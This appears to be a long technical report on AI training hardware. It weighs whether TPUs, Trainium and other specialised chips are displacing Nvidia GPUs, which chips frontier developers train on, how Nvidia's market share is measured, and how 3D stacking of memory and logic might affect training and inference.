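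AI coding agents may do more to lower the barrier. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system in which agents write kernels and search for faster variants, using stored knowledge about each chip. The kernels were correct in all 480 combinations of operation and platform that Meta tested. They sped up production work by 1.25 to 17 times, and development took hours instead of weeks. Some were for proprietary chips whose code did not appear in the AI models' training data, so agents can apparently write kernels for a chip that lacks the large stock of public code CUDA has.

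These results come mostly from recommendation systems, which are easier to check than a long training run. A slightly wrong kernel can keep damaging a model for weeks without stopping the run. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) concluded that existing AI methods could not consistently produce correct kernels that were fast enough for production. Coding agents have improved a lot in the year since.

Jeremy Nixon, whose start-up Infinity writes software for AI chips, says its agents rebuilt a CUDA-like software stack for the chip start-up D-Matrix in 10 hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). The article does not compare the software's speed with CUDA's. It also quotes Bing Xu, the founder of another AI software start-up, as saying that engineers still need to verify and optimise AI-written code.

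### Nvidia's reply

Buck argues that coding agents are "actually accelerating CUDA adoption". He says agents write and tune CUDA kernels for new models, and are more productive because they can build on Nvidia's many libraries. Another Nvidia vice-president, Ankit Patel, says the company uses agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely. When Huang was still chief executive, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the number of agents using software tools to grow exponentially.

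*KForge* partly supports Nvidia's position. Its agents wrote kernels that ran a model faster on a B200 than TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own software for running language models, so even well-tuned GPU code can still be made faster.

But Nvidia's competitors probably have more to gain. If a GPU kernel already reaches 80% of its best possible speed and the equivalent kernel for a newer chip reaches 20%, agents could make the GPU kernel at most 1.25 times as fast, but the other kernel up to five times as fast. Nvidia would still have an advantage in the weeks after a new idea appears, because researchers usually try it on GPUs first. It would also keep the trust that comes from years of use, which matters most in expensive training runs.

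### What would show that the barrier has gone

The best test would be for a company without special help from Google or Amazon to move a large mixture-of-experts training program, written for GPUs with custom kernels, to TPU 8t or Trainium. The barrier would be very low if, within a week or two, the company's engineers reached about the same share of the chip's peak speed as on GPUs, and the model learned equally well.

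The test should also cover new kinds of layer. When researchers publish one, fast kernels for TPUs and Trainium would need to appear within days of the CUDA version. A series of MLPerf training results on TPUs or Trainium from companies other than Google and Amazon would be further evidence. If those companies still needed months of work, or help from the chipmaker's engineers, GPUs would still have a software advantage.

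## Which chips frontier models have been trained on

Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs since the first generation, released in 2023. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used Nvidia GPUs for the training runs they have described. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and GPUs, but it isn't publicly clear which of them trained any particular Claude model. One of these five developers therefore clearly trains on specialised chips, and a second does so to an unknown extent, so specialised chips have not displaced GPUs in the strictest sense of being used for most frontier training runs.

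In the main training run, a model learns from scratch, mostly by predicting text. The developer then trains it further, often with reinforcement learning, and runs it for users. Each stage can use different chips, so a claim that a chip "powers" a model may refer to any of these stages. The table shows what is known about the main run. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and cover research and running models as well as training.

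| Developer | Chips for the main run | Basis | Compute at the end of 2025, millions of H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | stated for some models, assumed for the rest | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | TPUs | stated in papers and model cards | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) |
| Anthropic | unknown mix of TPUs, Trainium and GPUs | use of all three is known, the split is not | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) |
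| Meta | Nvidia GPUs | stated for the Llama models | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | company statements about its data centres | 0.64 (0.59 to 0.79) |

### Google and Apple

Google's Gemini Team wrote in its first paper that it trained the models on TPU v4 and TPU v5e chips. It trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on a large fleet of TPU v4s across several data centres. Google DeepMind says it also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on TPUs.

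Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists TPUs as the training hardware, and JAX and Pathways, Google's system for running one job across many chips, as the software. The card also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so TPUs were used for the main training run and not just for later training. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon, its October 2026 model, lists the same hardware and software, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

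Google's recent model cards list TPUs as the hardware used to train Gemini but omit the TPU generation, the number of chips and how long they were used. They therefore don't show whether training was cheaper or more efficient than it would have been on GPUs.

Google's training effort is probably about as large as OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and development, and DeepMind roughly a million. The DeepMind figure is rough because Epoch AI derived it from an expense line in Alphabet's accounts that also covers philanthropy and legal costs.

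Apple reported in 2024 that it had also trained its own models on TPUs, using 8,192 TPU v4 chips to train its server language model from scratch and 2,048 TPU v5p chips to train a smaller one for iPhones. Apple is not a frontier developer, so this counts towards specialised chips' share of all training compute but not their share of frontier runs. It is still evidence against Huang's view that only Anthropic's unusual financing explains the demand for TPUs from outside Google, since Apple did not need Google's money to train a model.

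In addition to using TPUs, Apple has reportedly bought Nvidia GB300 racks for $3.7 million to $4 million each, according to Epoch AI. In January 2026, Apple announced that its next generation of models would be based on Gemini, which reduces its need to train large models itself.

### Anthropic and Project Rainier

According to its early model cards, Anthropic trained Claude on hardware from Amazon's and Google's clouds. Both clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs as well as their own chips, so this doesn't show which chips Anthropic used.

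The strongest evidence that Anthropic trains on specialised chips is Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for it and filled with Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the main site, in Indiana, had about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025. The site's computing capacity equalled that of 470,000 H100s, or about 40% of Anthropic's total. A second site in Mississippi, with the capacity of about 200,000 H100s, is probably Anthropic's too, although that claim comes from an industry analyst.

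Amazon has said that Anthropic uses Rainier to build Claude as well as to run it. The size of the Indiana site also suggests training, because a large training run needs its chips close together on a fast network, while a finished model can run from many smaller sites. This evidence doesn't show that any particular Claude model had its main training run on Trainium2. Anthropic could have used Rainier for reinforcement learning, smaller experiments or its less capable models.

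Epoch AI's estimate that Trainium2 used about half of Anthropic's electric power is also uncertain, with a range of 35% to 70%. Epoch AI inferred this share from the size of Rainier, and the total of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The estimate of Anthropic's total compute is less sensitive to Trainium2's share, and would be only 15% lower if that share were 80% instead of 20%.

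How Anthropic divides the rest between TPUs and GPUs is unknown. The Indian Express reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the deal, that Google is supplying chips for data centres that Anthropic is building in New York, Texas and elsewhere. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic relies heavily on Nvidia and wants to depend on it less.

In 2026 Anthropic added large amounts of both specialised chips and GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Rainier's Indiana site grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic seems to be taking whatever capacity it can get, so its large orders for TPUs and Trainium are weaker evidence that it prefers those chips than they might seem.

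### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI left the hardware out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It has been more open about some later models. In February 2026 it said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on Nvidia's GB200 systems.

Epoch AI estimated the size of OpenAI's whole fleet from the electric power that OpenAI disclosed, assuming that its purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, was 1.64 million H100e, close to the first estimate of 1.74 million. The agreement supports the size of the fleet but not the mix of chips, because Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI mostly used Nvidia's. That assumption is reasonable for 2025. OpenAI has also made deals for AMD GPUs, Trainium and its own Broadcom chip, but Epoch AI assumes that it used none of them on a significant scale that year.

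Meta has been the most specific about its training chips. It trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, using about twice the computation of GPT-4. In 2025 it used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Meta also owns AMD GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates make up about 20% of its compute, and designs its own MTIA chips, but neither type appears in the record of these runs.

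SpaceXAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s in Oracle's cloud. It then built its own data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had at least 110,000 GB200s. Together they had about 87% of SpaceXAI's estimated compute. SpaceXAI rented most of the rest, and estimates of its chips are less certain.

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e. If all of DeepMind's compute was TPUs, and Anthropic used TPUs for everything that wasn't Trainium2, specialised chips made up 45% of this. If DeepMind's mix matched Google's overall mix, which is about a quarter Nvidia, and Anthropic had no TPUs, the share was 28%. The true figure is probably in between, which means frontier developers use specialised chips at least as much as the rest of the industry does. These are shares of capacity, and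 companies divide their capacity differently between training and running models, so the share of frontier training could be higher or lower.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla's Dojo is the best-known specialised training chip that failed to replace GPUs at the company that designed it. Tesla intended to use it to train driving software on video from its cars, and presented the first chip, the D1, in 2021.

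The D1 had 354 small cores and kept its fast memory on the die instead of in HBM stacks beside it. Tesla joined 25 D1s into a "training tile" that could do about 9 petaFLOP/s in BF16, roughly as much as nine H100s. Tesla planned to connect 120 tiles, or 3,000 chips, into an "ExaPOD".

An ExaPOD would have had the arithmetic speed of about 1,100 H100s. By the end of 2024, Tesla had installed a cluster of about 50,000 H100s in Texas. Matching that cluster with Dojo would have taken about 45 ExaPODs, even if Dojo's chips had reached the same share of their rated speed as the H100s.

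Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, after about 20 engineers left to found a start-up, DensityAI. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said it made no sense for Tesla to split its resources between two quite different chip designs. Tesla was also designing the AI5 and AI6, chips for its cars and robots, which Musk expected to be excellent at running models and "at least pretty good for training". In January 2026 Musk said Tesla would restart work on Dojo3 because the AI5 design was in good shape. For now Tesla trains on Nvidia hardware.

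Dojo fits the earlier arithmetic on design costs, since a company that needs only about 50,000 chips will struggle to recover the cost of designing its own. Tesla also had a second chip programme that needed the same engineers. Google and Amazon can spread their design costs over millions of chips, some of which they rent to other companies. Dojo is therefore good evidence that buying many GPUs isn't enough to make designing a training chip worthwhile, but it is weak evidence about TPUs and Trainium.

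### Each designer's share of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI compute equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips accounted for about 65% of it and Google's TPUs for about 18%. In the same series, Nvidia's share was 100% in the first quarter of 2022.

Much of this apparently steep fall comes from gaps in the data. Epoch AI's figures start at the beginning of 2022 for Nvidia, in the last quarter of that year for Google, and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The early total therefore leaves out all the TPUs that Google had installed before late 2022. Nvidia's true starting share was below 100%, but nobody has published a good estimate of how far below.

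The quarterly figures are a better guide than the cumulative share. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied between 61% and 65% of the compute sold in every quarter, with no clear trend. Its cumulative share kept falling only because its recorded share was higher in earlier quarters, for which the data include few competitors.

Google's share of new compute rose from 13% to 20% over those quarters, while Amazon's fell from 14% to 10%. Their combined share rose from 27% to 30%, with a dip to 22% at the end of 2024. So specialised chips gained a little, and Google took most of its gain from chipmakers other than Nvidia.

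Amazon's figures are the least certain. The quarterly data include 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI also notes that Amazon disclosed only 1.4 million deployed by early 2026. Some of the difference could be chips not yet installed. If the lower figure is closer to what Amazon received, the data overstate Amazon's share and understate Nvidia's.

The data also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI says they produce in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon produce theirs.

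These shares are evidence about the first sense of displacement, specialised chips' share of sales, but only indirect evidence about the second, their share of all training compute, because much of this capacity runs models instead of training them.

### Why published Nvidia shares differ so much

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market range from about 70% to 92%, and Epoch AI's figure is lower still. They differ mainly because they measure different things. The next table uses Epoch AI's quarterly data to divide the market in the third quarter of 2025 in three ways. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

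| Designer | Share of chips | Share of compute (H100e) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 38% | 61% | 77% |
| Google | 29% | 20% | 7% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 7% | 3% | 7% |

Nvidia sold less than 40% of the chips, but its share of compute was higher because each of its chips was more powerful than most of the others. Its share of spending was higher still because of its larger profit margin.

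Which chips are counted matters as much. Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves or rent them out, so a survey of chip sales can miss them. Excluding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's share of spending that quarter would have been 87%, or 95% if Huawei's chips were also excluded.

The 92% market share that The Indian Express gives Nvidia probably also leaves out most specialised chips. The newspaper puts Nvidia's 2025 revenue from AI chips at nearly $200 billion. If that were 92% of the whole market, all other designers together would have earned about $17 billion, but the same article puts TPU revenue alone in the tens of billions. GO Markets, a broker, cites analysts who think AMD may have about 10% of the market, which can't be true if Nvidia has 92% of the same market.

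Figures of around 70% often come from counting servers. The forecast that custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 leaves about 72% for GPUs, mostly Nvidia's.

Share of compute is the most useful of these measures for a question about training. Revenue share matters to investors because it shows who earns the profit, but a fall in Nvidia's prices would lower its revenue share without changing what anyone could train.

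### Sales to other companies

Google and Amazon are looking for customers beyond Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace as Alphabet Expects 2027 TPU Revenue* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip business reached an annual rate of $25 billion by October and that Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own operations. Alphabet reports demand for TPUs from nearly 100 customers. It has also partnered with Oracle and Crux AI and forecasts much higher TPU revenue for 2027.

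The $25 billion covers Amazon's whole chip business, which, as GO Markets points out, includes not only Trainium but also Graviton, its ordinary processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and security in its servers. Nvidia takes in that much about every three weeks. But Amazon also says customers' commitments for Trainium have grown to more than 20 times their earlier level, which is a better sign of future demand for the chip.

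Selling chips brings in money sooner than renting them out, but renting can earn more over the five or six years a chip is in use. This gives Amazon a reason to keep many of its chips for its own cloud while they are scarce.

These sales are evidence for displacement in the first sense. They are weaker evidence for the second, because the number of customers doesn't show how many train models. Vahdat names Citadel Securities, a trading firm that uses TPUs for its AI work, as one customer. Even if such firms train on TPUs, they add little to frontier training.

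Google and Amazon are meanwhile buying more Nvidia chips. Haranas reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said on 1 December that Amazon already has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs. Amazon plans to add 2 million GPUs over two years. If these were all Rubins, they would provide about 17.7 million H100e by their FP8 rating, nearly as much as all the AI compute chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

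At the end of 2025, Google owned Nvidia chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, a quarter of its total computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. It also agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026. Much of this capacity probably serves cloud customers who want Nvidia hardware, so it doesn't contradict Google's statements that it trains Gemini on TPUs. But it is evidence against displacement in the second sense, because the many companies that train smaller models in these clouds still want GPUs, and the two largest makers of specialised chips are spending heavily to supply them.

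## How chips are stacked and what stacking gains

GPUs and specialised training chips run into the same physical limits, and designers of both see stacking as a way round them.

### Why designers stack

The machine that prints circuits onto a wafer exposes one patch at a time, and a die cannot be larger than that patch. *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (Liu, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at 850 square millimetres. The biggest AI dies are already close to that limit, so a designer who wants more transistors in one package has to add another die, beside the first or on top of it.

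SRAM uses a lot of that space. In the chip that Liu and colleagues simulated, it fills 433 square millimetres of the logic die, while the matrix units fill 260. SRAM cells also barely got smaller between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, while other circuits shrank. A designer who puts SRAM on the newest process therefore pays more for almost no extra memory.

Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Nvidia's A100, from 2020, with the B200. BF16 speed grew about sevenfold and HBM bandwidth about fourfold, so the B200 can fetch only a little over half as many bytes for each operation as the A100. More HBM would help, but it must sit along the edge of the logic die, and doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. In a stack, connections can cover the whole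 face of the die, so bandwidth can grow as fast as arithmetic.

### How an HBM stack is built

HBM was the first kind of stacking that AI chips used in large numbers. A memory maker builds it in four steps:

1. It etches deep, narrow holes into a finished DRAM wafer and fills them with copper. These are through-silicon vias, or TSVs, and they carry power and data between layers.
2. It fixes the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds away the back until the copper shows.
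3. It adds tiny solder balls, called microbumps, to both sides of the wafer.
4. It cuts the wafer into dies, stacks them on a base die that manages traffic to and from the accelerator, and melts the solder to join them.

The top die needs no vias because nothing sits above it. According to Patel and colleagues, in the last step SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound, while Samsung and Micron press and heat one layer at a time.

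The vias take space from memory cells. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4, so the same amount of memory needs nearly twice as much silicon.

Height is limited too. The stack has to be level with the logic die beside it, which is as thick as a standard wafer, 775 micrometres. Sixteen DRAM dies and a base die therefore average about 46 micrometres each, including the solder between them. The top die is thicker to survive handling, which leaves less for the others.

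Memory makers could fit more layers by replacing solder microbumps with hybrid bonding. But the standards body JEDEC raised the height limit for HBM4, so manufacturers can keep using microbumps for now. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* forecasts the switch to hybrid bonding for the end of the decade. Patel and colleagues add that HBM, unlike logic dies, doesn't need the many extra connections that hybrid bonding provides.

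### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding joins two dies without solder. Each surface is a layer of oxide, a glass-like insulator, with copper pads set into it.

1. The chipmaker polishes both surfaces until they are extremely flat, with the copper very slightly below the oxide.
2. It aligns the two surfaces so that each pad faces its partner.
3. It presses them together, and the oxide surfaces stick.
4. It heats the pair slowly, a step called annealing. Chemical bonds form across the oxide, and the copper pads expand until they meet and fuse into continuous metal.

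Copper pads can sit much closer together than solder bumps, because solder melts and spreads during bonding while the copper stays solid.

A chipmaker can bond whole wafers and cut them up afterwards, or bond single dies onto a wafer. Wafer-to-wafer bonding is faster and more precise because one alignment positions hundreds of dies. The research institute imec and the equipment maker EV Group have shown a pitch of 0.2 micrometres this way. However, the dies on both wafers must be the same size, and a defective die makes the die bonded to it unusable.

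With die-to-wafer bonding, the chipmaker can test dies before bonding, use only the good ones, and combine dies of different sizes and from different manufacturing processes. It is slower, and the finest pitch shown in 2026 was 1 micrometre. AI accelerators combine large, expensive dies from different processes, so their makers have strong reasons to accept the coarser pitch.

A die has its transistors and wiring on one side, the face, and plain silicon on its back. In face-to-face bonding, the wiring of one die connects directly to the wiring of the other. In face-to-back bonding, signals have to pass through the silicon of one die, which requires vias. Vias are large compared with transistors and take up space that logic could use. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap* reports that TSMC's first generation of SoIC allowed only face-to-back stacking, and that the second allows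 both. A stack of three or more dies always needs vias, because a die in the middle has only one face and so can't bond face-to-face with both of its neighbours.

### From pitch to connections

If the connections form a square grid with a pitch of p micrometres, each takes up p × p square micrometres. A square millimetre then holds 1,000,000 ÷ p² of them.

| Pitch, micrometres | Example | Connections per square millimetre on a full grid |
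|---|---|---|
| 40 | microbumps in HBM | 625 |
| 9 | TSMC's first generation of SoIC | 12,300 |
| 6 | TSMC's SoIC since 2025 | 27,800 |
| 4.5 | TSMC's plan for 2029 | 49,400 |
| 3 | DRAM bonded to logic | 111,000 |
| 1.5 | Huawei's 2026 phone chip | 444,000 |

Halving the pitch quadruples the number of connections. The step from HBM's microbumps to TSMC's 6-micrometre bonding multiplies them by 44.

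Published signal counts are much lower than the grid allows. Broadcom gives 14,000 signals per square millimetre for face-to-face bonding and 1,500 for face-to-back. The first figure is about half the capacity of a 6-micrometre grid and more than a 9-micrometre grid could hold. Many of the other connections supply power, and some are spares or dummies that keep the surface even. In Huawei's phone chip, only 10% to 15% of the 50 million vertical connections carry signals. Face-to-back counts are lower still because the vias limit them.

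Some papers report the connection density of the full grid. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives 110,000 connections per square millimetre at a 3-micrometre pitch, almost exactly the number in the table. This is a fair measure of the technology, but not of how many data lines a chip would have.

Even the lower counts are far higher than HBM's. At 14,000 signals per square millimetre, the 2,048 data lines of an HBM4 stack would fit in about 0.15 square millimetres.

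### Cache on logic

The most established way to use stacking in a processor is to move its cache to a separate die, stacked with the cores. AMD has sold processors built this way for several years. Fujitsu's Monaka, a data-centre processor that Broadcom helped to design, has 144 cores on four dies made with TSMC's new 2-nanometre process. These dies are stacked face to face on SRAM cache dies made with the older and cheaper 5-nanometre process. The SRAM would hardly shrink on the newer process, so making it on the older one saves money.

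An AI accelerator could use the same method to get more cache, more arithmetic, or some of both. More cache saves energy because the chip reads less data from HBM. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of the energy that AI chips use, uses figures of 4.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading one bit from the A100's largest cache and 13.1 for reading it from HBM. By these figures, reading a bit from the cache instead of HBM saves almost two-thirds of the energy.

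Adding cache speeds up a chip only slightly when arithmetic is the limit, as it usually is in training. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, 32 times as much SRAM per core shortened prefill, the stage of inference most like training, by only about 16%. Moving the SRAM off the logic die would probably help training more by freeing space for matrix units. In their design, SRAM takes up more than half of the die.

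### DRAM on logic

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes two ways to put the main memory on top of the processor. The first adds computing circuits to the base die of an ordinary HBM stack. Bandwidth stays the same because the DRAM is unchanged, but data travels a shorter distance and moving it takes a half to a third of the power. The second uses a new stack with a much wider connection, which also increases bandwidth.

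In the custom version, the logic die is a grid of cores, and each core reads directly from the blocks of DRAM above it, called banks. There are so many connections that each can run slowly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues built a small example with 4,096 data lines at 266 megabits a second each, described in *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure Based on Wafer-Level Hybrid Bonding* (2023). HBM3 has 1,024 lines at about 7,200 megabits a second each and needs special high-speed circuits at both ends, which the bonded memory doesn't. The bonded memory used 12% as much energy per bit as GDDR6, the memory in many graphics cards, while HBM3 used 53% as much.

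Li and colleagues put the energy for hybrid-bonded DRAM at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules a bit, which is 77% to 83% below HBM. Those percentages imply about 3.9 picojoules a bit for HBM. Moving 10 terabytes a second means moving 80 trillion bits a second, so the power needed is:

- HBM: 80 trillion × 3.9 picojoules ≈ 310 watts
- bonded DRAM: 80 trillion × 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules ≈ 53 to 70 watts

The saving of about 250 watts is large for one chip, but there are reasons to expect less in practice.

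One reason is that data also has to travel inside the processor. Of the 13.1 picojoules that Karfakis and colleagues assign to reading a bit from the A100's HBM, only 4.6 are used by the memory and its link, and the other 8.5 are on-chip overhead. If stacking reduced only the 4.6 picojoules, to between 0.66 and 0.88, the total would fall by about 30% instead of 80%. The saving should be somewhere in between, because data that arrives directly above the core that needs it also travels a shorter distance inside the chip.

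HBM is also improving. Samsung now makes the base die of its HBM4 with a 4-nanometre logic process, and the voltage of the data connections has dropped from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, according to SemiAnalysis. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone roughly halves it. The 77% figure compares bonded DRAM with HBM3, which is two versions older than HBM4.

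Low capacity is the main weakness. The memory that Wang and colleagues built holds half a gigabyte and delivers 136 gigabytes a second. About 74 of them would reach 10 terabytes a second, but together they would hold only 37 gigabytes. Stacking more layers increases capacity. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites industry partners as saying that manufacturers can now reliably stack four DRAM layers, for 80 gigabytes or more. By comparison, a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

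Thinner layers may eventually close the gap. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, the company Saimemory showed eight DRAM layers stacked on one logic layer, each with about 3 micrometres of silicon. Together, the eight DRAM layers contain less silicon than a single layer of an HBM stack.

### Logic on logic

Designers can also stack one computing die on another. This fits two full-sized dies in the footprint of one, which gets round the limit on die size. It also shortens the wires between circuits, which saves power.

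The best public measurements come from Huawei. US export controls have cut it off from the most advanced lithography machines, so it has more reason than most companies to look for gains that don't depend on smaller transistors. Its Kirin 2026 phone chip splits processing blocks across two layers. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Tingbo He of Huawei reports that the chip has 55% more transistors per square millimetre than its flat predecessor. Wires on the folded paths are typically 20% shorter, and up to 70% shorter on some of the slowest paths.

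Huawei also reports that the chip's AI processor uses 66% less power for the same work. This saving probably comes mainly from the extra transistors rather than from shorter wires. Huawei used them to replace one large AI core and two small ones with four large cores. These can produce the same output at a much lower clock speed, so they need 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. By the same square rule, that cuts the energy of each switching operation by 58%. A flat chip with more silicon could save much the same amount of power, but it would take up more space.

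When Huawei ran the AI processor at full speed, the chip did 141% more work than its predecessor but produced more heat per square millimetre. Designers of training chips want as much speed as possible, so the full-speed results are a better guide for them than the power savings.

Stacking logic also makes the memory problem worse. Two stacked dies can do twice as many operations as one but have the same edge length for connecting HBM, so each operation gets half the memory bandwidth. A designer would need faster HBM, more cache, or DRAM in the stack to make up for this. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom and Fujitsu chose not to stack logic on logic in Monaka.

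### What simulations of stacked accelerators have found

No AI accelerator with DRAM bonded on top of its main processor was on sale when Liu and colleagues did their research, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, mostly of running models rather than training them.

*DeepStack*, a simulator from Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), models whole groups of chips. The team used it to compare stacked designs with the H100 and H200, which they scaled back to a 7-nanometre process so that every design used the same technology. Each group had 25,600 square millimetres of logic, or 32 large dies. For every 800 square millimetres of logic, the stacked designs had four layers of DRAM that held 64 gibibytes (69 gigabytes) and delivered 13.1 terabytes a second. The H200 had 141 gibibytes and 4.8 terabytes a second.

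Stacking made decode 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast when a chip group served 1,024 requests together, and up to 2.8 times as fast with one request at a time. In prefill, the stacked designs were about as fast as the H200. Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, and the standard stacked design had 27% lower arithmetic speed than the scaled H200.

Mo and colleagues also found that usable bandwidth peaked at about nine layers of DRAM, and that a 12-layer stack delivered 40% less. A chip has to request data before it needs it, and its buffers must have room for all the data in transit, which equals the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. If a read takes 400 nanoseconds, about as long as the A100 takes to reach its HBM, a chip needs 5.2 megabytes of buffer to use 13.1 terabytes a second. Each extra layer of DRAM raises this requirement, while its control circuits take space from the buffers and cores.

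The best number of layers was about nine for decode with small batches and two for prefill with large batches.

Liu and colleagues' simulator, VOXEL, shows why a stacked chip may not reach its rated bandwidth. A DRAM bank has to open a row before it can read from it, and changing rows takes time. In HBM, many banks share a set of data lines, so one bank can send data while another changes rows. In the stacked chip, each bank has its own lines, which are idle while it changes rows.

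The chip has 256 cores and eight layers of DRAM, with a total capacity of 192 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 12 terabytes a second. The researchers also tested other bandwidths. At 16 terabytes a second, the chip spent 43% of its decode time on row changes when the software spread all data evenly across the banks. When the software put data that the cores need at the same moment in different banks, that share fell below 15%. More bandwidth hardly sped up prefill.

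To check the VOXEL simulator, the researchers imitated a stacked chip on an existing processor that has many cores with their own SRAM. The two sets of results agreed to within 7%. This is good evidence that VOXEL models cores and data movement correctly, but weaker evidence of how manufactured stacks will perform, because they may fall short of their designs.

Other groups report larger gains for inference. Li, Xue and colleagues' designs ran models up to 3.6 times as fast as GPUs, and Li, Yin and colleagues' design averaged 3.25 times the speed of a group of GPUs and chips that compute inside memory. The researchers tuned these designs for the tasks they tested, so the speed-up for a general accelerator would probably be smaller.

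### What carries over to training

Because training resembles prefill more than decode, the prefill results are the better guide, and they show little gain in speed.

*TokenJoule* is one of the few studies that cover training directly. Karfakis and colleagues started from an A100 and replaced its HBM with stacked DRAM. They limited the stacked chip to 250 watts, against 400 for the A100, because it is hard to cool. They simulated eight chips working on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, and searched 726 designs for the fastest. A second version also had logic that was twice as fast and used half the energy.

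| Change to the A100 | Decode speed | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked DRAM only | 1.85 times | 1.17 times |
| Stacked DRAM and better logic | 2.06 times | 1.47 times |
| Better logic only, with HBM | not given | 1.11 times |

Decode gets most of its gain from the faster memory. In training, neither a faster processor nor faster memory does much alone, but together they add 47%, more than the sum of their separate gains. This is because a faster processor needs more data, and faster memory is useful only if the processor can keep up.

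The result for power is more favourable, since the chip with stacked DRAM trained 17% faster with a 250-watt limit than the A100 did with a 400-watt limit. If both chips used their full limits, it did almost 90% more training per watt. At a 200-watt limit, however, it was 7% slower than the A100.

The benefit would probably be smaller for newer chips, because they use a smaller share of their power to read HBM. At 3.9 picojoules a bit, a B300 using its full bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second would need about 250 of its 1,400 watts for HBM. Bonded DRAM would save about 200 watts, or 14% of the total, plus whatever the shorter paths inside the chip saved. Training seldom uses the full bandwidth, so the saving on HBM would usually be smaller.

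More bandwidth also brings quickly diminishing returns. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (2026) simulates training Qwen 3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 8 to 32 GPUs with DRAM arranged across their whole surface. These designs reach 88 and 118 terabytes a second, four to six times as much as Rubin. They train faster than a GPU with HBM stacked on top, but further increases in bandwidth and capacity shorten each training step only slightly, because the speed of the arithmetic has become the limit.

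Part of that gain came from memory capacity, which matters more in training than in inference. A chip running a model mainly stores the weights and a record of the conversation. Training adds the intermediate results for the backward pass (the activations), a correction for each weight (the gradients) and the optimiser state, which in the most common method is two running averages for each weight.

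*Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a model with 11 billion parameters, whose weights take up roughly 40 gigabytes. At 4 bytes per number, training the model requires 44 gigabytes for the weights, 44 for the gradients and 88 for the optimiser state, a total of 176 gigabytes before any activations. A Rubin GPU could hold all of this, but a chip with 80 gigabytes of stacked DRAM could not. Running the same model in a 16-bit format requires only 22 gigabytes for the weights.

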